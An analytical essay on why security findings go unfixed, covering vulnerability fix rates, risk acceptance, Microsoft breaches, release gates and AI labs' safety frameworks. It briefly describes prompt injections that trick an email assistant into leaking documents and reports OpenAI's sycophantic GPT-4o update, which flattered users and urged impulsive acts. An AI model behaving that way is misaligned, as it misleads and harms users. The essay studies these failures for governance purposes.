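The ledger's reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083 and the dashboard shows 5,087 reports, so the two records nearly match on how many findings reached maintainers. They differ on how many of those findings have been patched, with 217 in the ledger and 629 on the dashboard. Cornelißen compared the records and concluded that the 217 are part of the 629. A likely reason for the gap is that Anthropic keeps a finding's details secret until its disclosure window closes, usually about 45 days after a patch, and may not mark it as fixed in the ledger before then. Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's analyses, noticed a mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. Since then the ledger's count has risen by 15 and the dashboard's by 208.

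VulnCheck's own tally of 442 CVE records credited to Anthropic also fits the higher number better, because projects usually publish these records when they have a fix. The 629 may not be exact either, because some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic has used Claude to search for those patches.

The fix rate depends even more on the denominator than on whether the numerator is 217 or 629. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a candidate as only a crash or a hypothesis. Some candidates are false alarms or repeats, and maintainers can't fix the real ones until somebody reports them. If the denominator were candidates, the rate would fall every time Anthropic ran another scan, even if maintainers had fixed everything they had received. Dividing 629 by the 5,087 reports gives 12.4 per cent.

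That rate is still unfair to maintainers who received their reports last week. Tracking one group of reports over time would be better, but Anthropic doesn't publish figures for that. The totals do set a rough limit. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May, about six in ten of those reports would have had no patch more than five months later. The limit is rough because Anthropic has since removed some reports as duplicates.

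VulnCheck also misread the ledger's duplicates, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of its own findings, but Garrity took the duplicates as proof that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic holds on to them. That danger is real but smaller in scale. In September the ledger included 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

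VulnCheck's headline rate is about twenty times too low, but VulnCheck was right that fixes lag far behind findings. Anthropic (2026) itself wrote in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and that finding flaws had become easier than the work that follows.

### Code owners and volunteers

Organisations that scan their own code have reported much better results. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Business customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch, by which time open-source maintainers had patched 97.

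Anthropic's explanation is that the businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who have to go through coordinated disclosure. This is plausible, because a developer who finds a flaw in the company's own product doesn't have to look for a contact, convince a stranger or wait for a reply, and can ask a manager for time. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from a foundation that hosts open-source projects, describes maintainers who often check reports, write patches and release them in their spare time.

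But the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to ownership. Anthropic reports that businesses made 2,100 patches, but not how many flaws they found or how many businesses took part. With 100 businesses, that would average 21 patches each, and with 1,000, about two. A business could also have left most of its findings unfixed without lowering the total.

The flaws were probably different too, since the businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, which is weaker than Mythos and may have found simpler flaws. About a third of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers by late May were high or critical in severity, and these took two weeks to patch on average. A business may be able to change a program in an afternoon if only its own staff use it, but the maintainer of a library used in thousands of products has to avoid breaking any of them and prepare an announcement that will not help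 attackers.

The businesses could also wait to scan until they had developers free, whereas many maintainers received reports they had not asked for. Most of the reports to maintainers were less than 90 days old in May, so many patches were still to come.

Firefox is also open-source software, so public code can't explain why volunteers are slower. Mozilla has paid engineers, established tests and a security team. The curl project, which signed up for Anthropic's scans, had also dealt with most of a batch of 45 reports by the time its lead developer wrote about them. Pay, preparation and having asked for the reports may therefore matter as much as owning the code. If so, a maintainer with paid time could come much closer to Mozilla's results. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure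 open-source software. The fund will do more to close the gap between findings and fixes if it pays for maintainers' time than if it pays for more scans.

Large companies can also end up in the volunteers' position. A central red team can send a product team hundreds of findings that the product team didn't request or plan time for, even though both work for the same employer.

### Fewer and better-proven reports

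Finders can reduce the load on maintainers by doing more of the checking themselves. Firms working for Anthropic reproduce each finding, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write the report. Anthropic says several maintainers are short of capacity and that some have asked it to send reports more slowly.

The unreviewed reports show what happens without this work. Poireault notes that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 of them directly to maintainers. A month later the dashboard showed 3,225, after Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings. About a third of the reports had therefore been repeats or mistakes, and maintainers may have had to read them to find that out. Finders can merge duplicates with much less effort than recipients can, because only the finder sees the whole batch.

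Cornelißen also runs a small AI-assisted scheme, KIberschutz, which checks every finding and adds a reproducible proof before reporting it. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. That is eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's average of seven and a half, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. Better checking may explain it, but so may flaws that were easier to fix or projects that were more responsive. Cornelißen also has an interest in presenting the scheme well.

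While a finder checks a suspected flaw, the maintainer doesn't know about it and an attacker with a similar model may find it. The finder can limit this risk by checking the most dangerous candidates first, reporting them immediately, and holding minor ones until the project has dealt with earlier reports. Inside a company, when the product team is overloaded, a red team will usually achieve more by reproducing and grouping its existing findings than by running another scan.

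### Patches and automated repair

Reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which curl uses, come with proposed fixes, according to Gooding (2026) in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. A good patch saves the maintainer from writing one, but the maintainer still has to understand the flaw, review the change and test it.

Say a developer needs one hour to confirm a finding, four to write a fix, and three to review, test and release it. If a proposed patch cuts the four hours to one, each finding takes five hours instead of eight. A team that used to manage 200 fixes a month can now manage 320, but if 600 findings arrive each month, that is still little more than half. A bad patch can make a fix take longer, because the developer has to work out why the patch is wrong before starting again.

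Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* explains that Claude Security describes each flaw, its likely impact and how to reproduce it, then generates instructions for a targeted patch. The user can open these in a coding tool and work through the fix with the AI. This suits company developers who know the code and can approve the change themselves, but it helps a maintainer only if somebody has time to use it.

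Automation can also speed up the installation of fixes. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for Qualys, argues that no incremental investment in staff, tools or process will close the gap. It says software should confirm which flaws are exploitable and repair them without waiting for a person at each step. People would set the rules for when the software may act. If a system can't be patched quickly, the software could block the attack another way, such as by isolating the machine.

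Qualys sells such a system, and its data do not prove the case for it. The data show that organisations fell behind, but do not compare those that use automated repair with those that do not. Organisations also closed 68 per cent more cases in the latest year than in the year before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that existing methods have reached a limit. Automatic updates make good sense on office laptops, where a company can try a patch on a few machines and reverse it if something breaks. A person should usually approve changes to a hospital's or power station's systems, since a faulty patch can cause an outage as bad as the attack it was meant to prevent.

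### Removing whole classes of flaw

A team can also keep its backlog down by preventing a common kind of flaw. About two-thirds of the CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard concern memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. Programming languages such as Rust rule out most of these errors, which programmers have to avoid themselves in older languages such as C.

If two-thirds of the 600 monthly findings in the earlier example were memory errors and the team could prevent them all, new findings would fall back to 200 a month. The backlog would then stop growing even if the team could make only 200 fixes a month, a larger effect than any plausible increase in repair speed would have.

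The two-thirds share probably overstates what other products would gain. Anthropic scanned many projects written in C or similar languages, and memory errors are easy to confirm because the program often crashes. But memory errors are also common among the flaws that attackers use. CyberScoop lists the five most frequent weaknesses among the KEV flaws that Verizon studied, and at least three are memory errors.

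Rewriting old code is slow and can introduce new bugs, so replacing a whole product rarely makes sense. Developers can begin with new code and with the parts that read files or messages from strangers, where a memory error is most dangerous. The same developers are also needed for the backlog, and this work may take a year or more to show benefits. A team that measures itself only by how many tickets it closes will keep putting this work off.

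One design change can sometimes fix many flaws in an AI product. Testers may find hundreds of prompt injections that trick an email assistant into leaking documents. Requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends files would block most of these attacks, including ones nobody has found yet, but the product's managers would have to accept a less convenient assistant.

### Limits on intake

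Some projects have responded by accepting fewer reports, or none for a while. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused all its security operations from 17 September to 6 October 2026. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that unpaid volunteers, who do most of the triage and patching in that field, needed a break. They watched for emergencies during the pause, but none occurred.

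A break can keep volunteers from quitting, but it doesn't reduce the number of flaws. Reports arrived at only slightly below their usual rate while the OpenJS team was away, so the team returned to a backlog. The team published 34 CVE records in September, its highest monthly number so far, although it stopped halfway through the month.

Choosing which reports to accept is less drastic than refusing them all. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), only projects that enrol receive the service's unreviewed reports, and it is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A maintainer who is behind on those has little reason to ask for more. But the rule also reduces the work of Anthropic's reviewers, because enrolled projects check the reports themselves.

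A company has less excuse for turning findings away, since it can hire staff, as Bank of America did with its contractors, or delay a feature. If a product team is overwhelmed, it could agree with the red team on a temporary cap for minor findings. The cap should have an end date, and critical findings should still go through at once. The red team has to keep the findings it holds back and include them in the reported backlog. Otherwise the product team will appear to have caught up when it is only receiving fewer reports.

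## Deciding to leave a flaw unfixed

A team that receives 600 findings a month and can fix only 200 will leave most of them unfixed. Even a team with plenty of developers has good reasons to leave some flaws alone. The company may be about to withdraw the affected feature, or the fix might break something customers depend on. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so a company can only limit the damage or remove the feature that is exposed to it.

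Suppose fixing a flaw would cost $40,000 in developers' time, and the flaw has a 2 per cent chance each year of costing the company $100,000. The expected loss is $2,000 a year. If the product has five years left, the repair would save about $10,000, so leaving the flaw looks sensible.

But the same event may also cost customers money. If they would lose $5 million, the combined expected loss is $102,000 a year, and the repair is worth its cost within five months. A manager who counts only the company's losses would still leave the flaw unfixed.

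The 2 per cent is also usually a guess. If the true figure were 20 per cent, the company alone could expect to lose $100,000 over five years, more than the repair costs. When a decision changes that easily, someone should look for better evidence before making it. An average loss is also the wrong basis for a decision if the flaw could kill people.

### Risk acceptance and silent deferral

*Risk acceptance* is a recorded decision to leave a known flaw unfixed, signed by someone accountable. *Silent deferral* also leaves the flaw unfixed, but nobody makes that decision. A developer postpones the fix to the next quarter, then to the one after, and each delay is too small to need approval.

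Help Net Security's *Security debt is becoming a governance issue for CISOs* describes old flaws that have survived several rounds of planning. They are often in code that teams hesitate to change, such as shared components or programs that bring in revenue. Arguments about them tend to be over who owns the repair, who pays for it and which teams may grant an exception. Chris Wysopal of the scanning vendor Veracode told Help Net Security that companies should make risk acceptance formal and set targets, such as cutting critical security debt by a quarter in six months. A company with such a target should keep counting accepted flaws as open, because otherwise managers can meet the target by accepting flaws instead of fixing them.

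A sound record lets a stranger understand the decision a year later. Here are two invented examples:

| Entry | Software flaw | AI model flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | A specially made spreadsheet crashes a payroll program's export service for ten minutes | A meeting assistant credits a remark to the wrong person in about 2 per cent of summaries |
| Evidence | The red team crashed a test copy five times out of five | Testers found 40 wrong summaries in 2,000 |
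| Who could be harmed | Employees of 300 customers, who might get their wages late | Employees whose managers blame them for a colleague's words |
| Reason for leaving it | A new export service arrives in May; a repair now would take six weeks and could break tax exports | New instructions only cut the rate from 3 to 2 per cent; the supplier expects a better model in spring |
| Interim protection | Only payroll administrators can upload files; the service restarts itself | Every remark links to the recording; the assistant stays off in disciplinary meetings |
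| Signatory | Head of the payroll division | Head of the office software division |
| Expiry date | 31 May 2027 | 30 April 2027 |
| What reopens it early | A customer's file crashes the service, someone publishes the attack, or the new service is late | A monthly test finds 30 or more wrong summaries in 1,000, or a wrong summary harms someone |

Whoever signs the decision to leave a flaw unfixed should be senior enough to bear the possible loss. A team leader who can spend only $5,000 without permission should not be allowed to accept a possible loss of $5 million. Seniority solves only part of the problem, because an employee who is wrongly dismissed suffers a loss that no executive can bear for them. When outsiders carry the risk, the company should normally tell them enough to protect themselves.

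When the record accepting the flaw expires, the finding should return to the backlog with its original severity. Renewal should require a new signature, preferably from someone more senior, because automatic renewal would again allow the fix to be put off without anyone explicitly deciding to do so.

Somebody also has to watch for the events that reopen the decision. For a model flaw, the trigger must be somewhat above the accepted failure rate, or chance alone will keep setting it off. If the assistant still fails 2 per cent of the time, a monthly test of 1,000 summaries will find 30 or more wrong ones only about one month in fifty. If the rate has doubled to 4 per cent, the test will find that many about 19 times in 20.

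### The sign-in flaw at Microsoft

Andrew Harris, a security engineer at Microsoft, spent several years trying to get the company to act on a flaw that Russian hackers later used. ProPublica told his story in 2024. The flaw was in Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), which let people log on once and then use nearly all their work programs, including cloud-based ones.

AD FS confirmed each user's identity with a digitally signed pass, called a token. An attacker who broke into a customer's own server could steal the signing key and forge tokens for any user. The forged tokens looked genuine, so the customer probably wouldn't notice the attack.

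Harris discovered the problem after investigating a 2016 break-in and took it to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that decides which reported flaws need attention. Its staff declined to act because an attacker would first have to get into the customer's server. They placed the "security boundary" at that server and did not think an attacker crossed another one by moving from there into the cloud. Former employees told ProPublica that the term had no formal definition at the time.

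They also described a team too small for the hundreds or thousands of reports that arrived each month. Dustin Childs, who had worked there, said staff learned to look for ways to reach "won't fix". Staff often told researchers that a flaw would be dealt with in "v-next", the next version of the product, which could be years away.

Harris then went to the team that ran the sign-in products and proposed that customers temporarily switch off the single logon that connected their own servers to the cloud. By his account, everyone agreed that the flaw was a huge issue, but nobody wanted to move quickly. A product manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers. Switching off the logon would also stop federal employees from using their required smart cards to reach the cloud, which could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a large Pentagon contract. Microsoft would also lose an advantage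 over Okta, a rival whose users had to sign on twice. Harris recalled hearing that this was "a business decision, not a technical one."

Three later events could have reopened that decision:

- In late 2017 the security company CyberArk published the attack, which it called Golden SAML, with a demonstration of how it worked.
- In 2018 Harris and a colleague realised that forged tokens would also get past multifactor authentication, such as a code sent by text message.
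- In March 2019 two researchers from Mandiant, another security company, presented the attack at a conference and released tools for it.

Harris took the first two to the response center, which did not change its position. After CyberArk's publication he also appealed to senior managers, who sent him back to the center. He left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later the SolarWinds attack became public. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software and used forged tokens to reach some victims' email and data in the cloud. Microsoft then advised customers to switch off the single logon, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. The replacement product the manager had mentioned in 2017 became available in 2022.

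Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It said its assessment had gone through multiple reviews and matched the industry consensus, and that it weighs disruption to customers, how easily attackers could use a flaw and what protections exist. Researchers from several companies had been dismissive when CyberArk described the attack in a private chat, which supports the claim of consensus. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2021 that attackers had used the technique in only nine (15 per cent) of the 60 cases identified by then. Even a perfect fix would therefore have prevented only part of the damage.

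The account depends heavily on Harris, who now works for CrowdStrike, a competitor. But three former colleagues remembered him complaining about the decision at the time, and a New York Police Department official confirmed that Harris had warned the department about the flaw.

It was reasonable to keep the single logon on by default, since switching it off would have disrupted many customers. The case for keeping quiet about the risk was weaker, especially after CyberArk had published the attack. At least one customer, the police department, preferred the disruption to the risk and switched the feature off when it learned of the flaw. The response center had ruled the flaw outside its scope, and the product team had chosen to wait for a replacement that had no firm date. As Harris described these decisions, neither set a date or event that would force anyone to reconsider.

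### A key that stayed valid

Silent deferral is clearer in a separate attack on Microsoft. In May and June 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of government and industry experts that investigated major cyberattacks, traced how the group got in and published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

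The attackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Companies regularly replace such keys, a practice called *rotation*, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated rotation for its business accounts and planned to do the same for consumer accounts, whose keys staff still changed by hand. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. But that year a manual change contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether.

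It was reasonable for Microsoft to pause key rotation after it caused an outage. But Microsoft had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams how old the active keys were, and it had not finished the automated replacement. The key still worked more than two years after its planned retirement. If the pause had had an expiry date, someone would have had to restart rotation or explain why not.

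A second flaw made the key much more powerful. Microsoft had combined its lists of consumer and business keys without properly updating the software that told them apart, so some programs accepted a consumer key for business email. The State Department noticed the intrusion first, using detailed logs that it paid extra for.

The Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and judged that the company gave security too little priority when it stopped rotating its consumer signing keys. It wanted the chief executive to hold senior officers accountable for a public reform plan with dates. It also suggested that Microsoft prioritize security work over new features until security had substantially improved.

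### Microsoft's reforms

Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) promised to base part of top executives' pay on progress against security plans and milestones. This addresses a real problem, since former employees told ProPublica that product managers' pay had depended on releasing new features. But an executive can meet every milestone without fixing a flaw that was left out of the plan, as the one Harris found might have been. Executive pay alone also does little to change the incentives of a manager several levels down. Practical 365's *Practical protection* reports that performance evaluations are now "supposed to be" tied to security too.

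Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) announced deputy chief information security officers for every engineering division and for key security functions, who together form a council responsible for the company's overall cyber risk. GeekWire reported that the 13 deputies in the product groups report to the office of Microsoft's chief information security officer. They are therefore close to the developers but have a boss outside the product team. According to Computer Weekly, there were 14 deputies by 2025, and all had inventoried and ranked their risks.

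Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the engineering effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. The company first gave the 34,000 figure in September 2024, so it probably describes the first 11 months rather than a continuing rate. Because the figure is a full-time equivalent, it doesn't show how many people stopped their other work. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputes the claim that this was the largest such effort in history, because Microsoft did not halt development of its main products as it had in the early 2000s.

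Microsoft's latest progress report, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The previous report covered 28 objectives, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*. If the list has not changed, ten objectives fall into none of those groups.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that the company now has a centralised risk register and has fixed more than 550,000 critical and high-risk flaws in open-source components. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many such flaws remain. The register is closer to what the Harris case lacked. Outsiders could judge it if Microsoft published how many risks its managers had accepted, how old those risks were and how often someone had renewed their acceptance.

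Nearly all the evidence of progress comes from Microsoft. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *Accountability, oversight and AI* that company leaders said they were seeing results from the reforms. TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* describes a fairly hopeful reaction to the first report, while Schmidt, in *Microsofts Secure Future Initiative*, dismisses the initiative as "security theater". According to Practical 365, it is difficult to tell from outside whether the initiative is working, which is a fairer conclusion than either.

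An independent review of one Microsoft product is less encouraging, though it did not assess the reforms. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that federal reviewers had spent years asking how Microsoft encrypted data in GCC High, a cloud service for sensitive government work. In late 2024 they still had a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Their programme authorised the service anyway, with a warning to agencies, largely because much of the government already used it. Microsoft said it had provided comprehensive documentation and fixed problems where possible, and it blamed the lack of a standard for the diagrams the reviewers wanted.

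Most of that review took place before the reforms. In it, officials accepted a risk they could not describe. Agencies could use the service during the review, so refusing it became more disruptive every year.

### How a flaw comes to look acceptable

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described two mechanisms that help explain why organisations tolerate dangerous flaws. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, which killed seven people. A rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had failed after a freezing night.

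In the *normalisation of deviance*, people get used to a departure from the original standard until it becomes the new one. The shuttle booster's designers had expected that hot gas would never damage the seals. Engineers first found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the seals still had enough safety margin, and approved further flights. Each safe return made the next case of damage look more ordinary. Vaughan stressed that the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures, so following the rules more strictly would not necessarily have saved the Challenger crew.

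NASA's shuttles had completed 24 successful missions before *Challenger*'s last launch, but that was weak evidence that the next flight would be safe. Even with a 12 per cent chance of disaster on every flight, 24 successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. A record without incidents is even weaker evidence for security flaws, because attackers learn. Nobody may use a flaw for years, and then many people may use it in the week after someone publishes a tool for exploiting it.

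Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organisation's structure keeps people from understanding a danger, even if nobody hides anything. Specialists divide up the work, each department sees its own part, and summaries lose detail as they move up the hierarchy. In 1985, for example, NASA's booster managers placed a formal restriction on launches because of the seals, then waived it for six flights in a row. The presidential commission on the accident found that top officials who approved *Challenger*'s last launch did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

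Both mechanisms fit the case of Microsoft's old signing key fairly well. A temporary pause in rotation became normal, and the teams concerned got no alert that the key was still active. The mechanisms fit the Harris case less well. Harris took his warning to other departments and up to a corporate vice-president, and by his account the product team understood the danger. Its managers had weighed the danger against sales, so better internal communication might not have changed their decision.

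A company can counter normalisation by comparing a flaw with the original standard, instead of with last year's exception, each time managers renew the exception. The record should also show how many times they have renewed it. To counter structural secrecy, the company can send the full record of every repeated renewal to someone above the person who signed it. NASA's leaders would have learned very little about the seals from a count of accepted risks on a slide.

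### How findings become an archive

Most findings enter an archive through ordinary housekeeping. Bulk closure is common, where a manager closes every ticket older than, say, two years. Some teams automate this. By default, a widely used GitHub tool labels a ticket as stale after 60 days without activity and closes it a week later.

Closing old tickets can be sensible, since many describe code that no longer exists. But a company that closes the oldest 1,000 of its 5,000 open findings without reading them cuts its backlog by a fifth without making its product safer. Staff could first check 100 of the 1,000 at random. If five still describe serious flaws, the whole group probably contains about 50, and someone should search for the rest.

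Flaws can also go unfixed because of reorganisations, which cost ethics staff in the Ali study their supportive managers. A ticket may belong to a team that no longer exists, or to a new manager who never agreed to the old deadline. Accepted risks need particular care because the new manager inherits a danger that someone else approved.

Microsoft now faces this problem with its register. Charlie Bell, who led the reforms, has moved to a role in engineering quality, and Hayete Gallot has taken over security, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface*. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026) describes further changes in the security business, including a consolidation of its engineering teams. After such changes, every open finding and accepted risk needs a new owner who has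 read it and agreed to take it. If nobody accepts an item within a few weeks, it should go to the manager who ordered the reorganisation.

Companies commission some test reports to show an auditor or a customer that a test took place, so staff archive them and never create tickets for the findings. An auditor can detect this by choosing five findings from last year's report and asking to see the ticket for each.

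### What an archive is still good for

A searchable archive of findings can reveal patterns that nobody sees in separate tickets. If 40 minor findings over three years all concern the part of a product that reads uploaded files, replacing that part may be better than making 40 repairs. If testers have repeatedly found that a chatbot gives worse medical answers in Spanish, the cause may be a lack of Spanish training data, and no single ticket would have justified adding more.

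Old findings can also become dangerous in combination, as the consumer key and the faulty key check did at Microsoft. A team should look for flaws that give an attacker the access another flaw requires. Microsoft now has an AI system that looks for such combinations across a cloud service's code, settings and network. Microsoft says its engineers confirmed more than 90 per cent of the system's findings. A team could give a similar system its old findings as a starting point, including those it once dismissed because an attacker would need to get inside first.

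Archived evidence can also show when a flaw returns. For software, developers can run the old attack automatically against each new version. For an AI model, testers can repeat the stored prompts and compare the failure rate with the original one. A new model may no longer have the flaw, even if no one worked on it, which gives staff a good reason to close the finding. If the rate has risen, the old decision to leave the flaw no longer holds.

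To be useful in these ways, each entry needs the original evidence, the affected version, the component and the reason for closing it. An entry marked only "won't fix" is nearly useless. The archive also needs protection, because a list of unfixed flaws with working attacks would save an intruder months of work. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that Russian state hackers had gained access to some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems by early 2024. A company can let many employees search short descriptions of old findings while giving only a few people access to the working attacks.

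## Deciding whether a product may ship

When a flaw turns up in a product that people already use, leaving it unfixed may be the least bad choice, because withdrawing the product would hurt customers who depend on it. Before a launch, the company can also delay the release. A *release gate*, a check that a product must pass before it ships, can give a finding far more force than a ticket does, because the product team can't launch until someone has dealt with the finding.

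A release gate is a check that a product must pass before it ships. How much force it gives a safety finding depends on who has to prove their case, who can overrule the result and whether anyone records the overruling. Companies use four main kinds of gate, often in combination.

| Gate | Who has to prove what | Who can override it | Record of an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Safety staff have to persuade the product team that a flaw justifies a delay | The product manager, by going ahead | Usually none |
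| Required sign-off | The product team has to satisfy the person who signs | Someone senior enough to sign instead, or to replace the signatory | The signature, but not any pressure behind it |
| Veto that executives can override | Safety staff have to justify an objection, and the executive has to justify overruling it | A named executive | Yes, if the rules require written reasons |
| Threshold fixed in advance | Either side, depending on how the company words the threshold | Whoever can grant an exception or change the threshold | A dated exception or change of policy |

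A required sign-off blocks a launch until someone approves it, while a veto lets the launch proceed unless someone objects. Suppose a red team needs two weeks to test a product but has had only four days when the launch date arrives. If the launch requires the team's sign-off, the product waits. If the team has only a veto, the product may ship because the team has not yet found anything definite to object to. A veto therefore gives product teams a reason to hand over products late.

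The wording of a threshold matters in a similar way. Suppose a company decides that its chatbot may give dangerous advice at most once in 1,000 answers, and blocks the launch only if tests show that the rate is above this limit. With 1,000 trials and the usual 95 per cent confidence, blocking the launch would require at least four failures. A chatbot that fails at twice the permitted rate would still ship about 86 per cent of the time.

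Alternatively, the company could allow the launch only if tests show that the failure rate is below the limit. That takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the same chatbot would pass only about once in 400 attempts. But the rule would also block a chatbot with half the permitted failure rate 78 per cent of the time. The company can block fewer acceptable products by running more trials and tolerating a few failures, which takes more time and computing power. The lenient rule is sensible if the worst outcome is an annoyed user. If a flaw could kill someone, the people who want to launch should have to prove that the product is safe enough.

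Whatever release approval process a company uses, an executive who overrules a safety objection should have to write down the finding and the reason for going ahead, as with any other risk the company accepts.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

All three companies publish procedures for severe risks, such as a model that could help someone attack important computer systems. These procedures mostly don't cover ordinary flaws, such as bad advice or an unpleasant manner.

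Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability may not ship until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and top management can approve or reject the recommendation.

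The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees release decisions. According to OpenAI (2025), it can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns, which gives it a veto over management. In September 2026 OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was joining the committee. The committee's members are directors, so a red-teamer's finding can prompt a veto only if it reaches them.

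In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with chapters on accepting risks and on who is responsible for managing them. OpenAI (2026) said it explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

Google DeepMind requires a form of sign-off under the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). According to the website ConductAtlas, the company must prepare a *safety case*, an argument that people outside the work can assess, showing that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. An "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve it before general release. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch. But the phrase could refer to any committee, with or without safety specialists, so safety staff have no clear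 right to decide. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

Anthropic's procedure has changed the most. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a model either to be far enough below the next capability threshold or to have the stronger safeguards for that threshold already. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The policy still allowed Anthropic to reduce the risk with interim measures until the required safeguards were ready. Under the 2025 rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together, so one safety official had a share in it.

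On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) also said the revision would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, includes a roadmap for safety work and a long chapter on risk reports, with procedures for publication and external review.

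Anthropic had a serious reason for the change, since a pause by one company does little good if a less careful competitor takes its customers. The drawback is that a risk report can't stop a launch by itself. Readers can criticise the company's argument, but somebody still has to act on the criticism. The officer's share in the decision may also have changed in the revision. A company can override a threshold that seems to allow no exceptions by rewriting the policy, as Anthropic did, though it did so publicly and on a known date.

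### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed several kinds of test.

OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

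Before the launch, the update generally did well on automated tests with fixed sets of questions. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. Users seemed to like the update in an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with the old one.

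None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy as a problem.

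OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The roll-out finished on Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as OpenAI wanted. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

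The company then promised to treat false statements, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's impression and the A/B test results are good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and promised to announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

The testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was. They had not named the flaw, and OpenAI did not say in its account how often the same people had doubts about updates that turned out well.

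### Why an impression loses to a number

Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic to OpenAI, pointing out that odd models are common during development, that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of other signals to look at.

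A tester who has only an impression that something is wrong with a model is at a disadvantage in a meeting about whether to release it. A score can fall below a set limit, but nobody can say how "off" a model has to feel before the company should delay its release. The manager can also forward a score to senior executives, who will not repeat the tester's hours of conversation with the model. The company can estimate the cost of a delay but can only guess at the possible harm.

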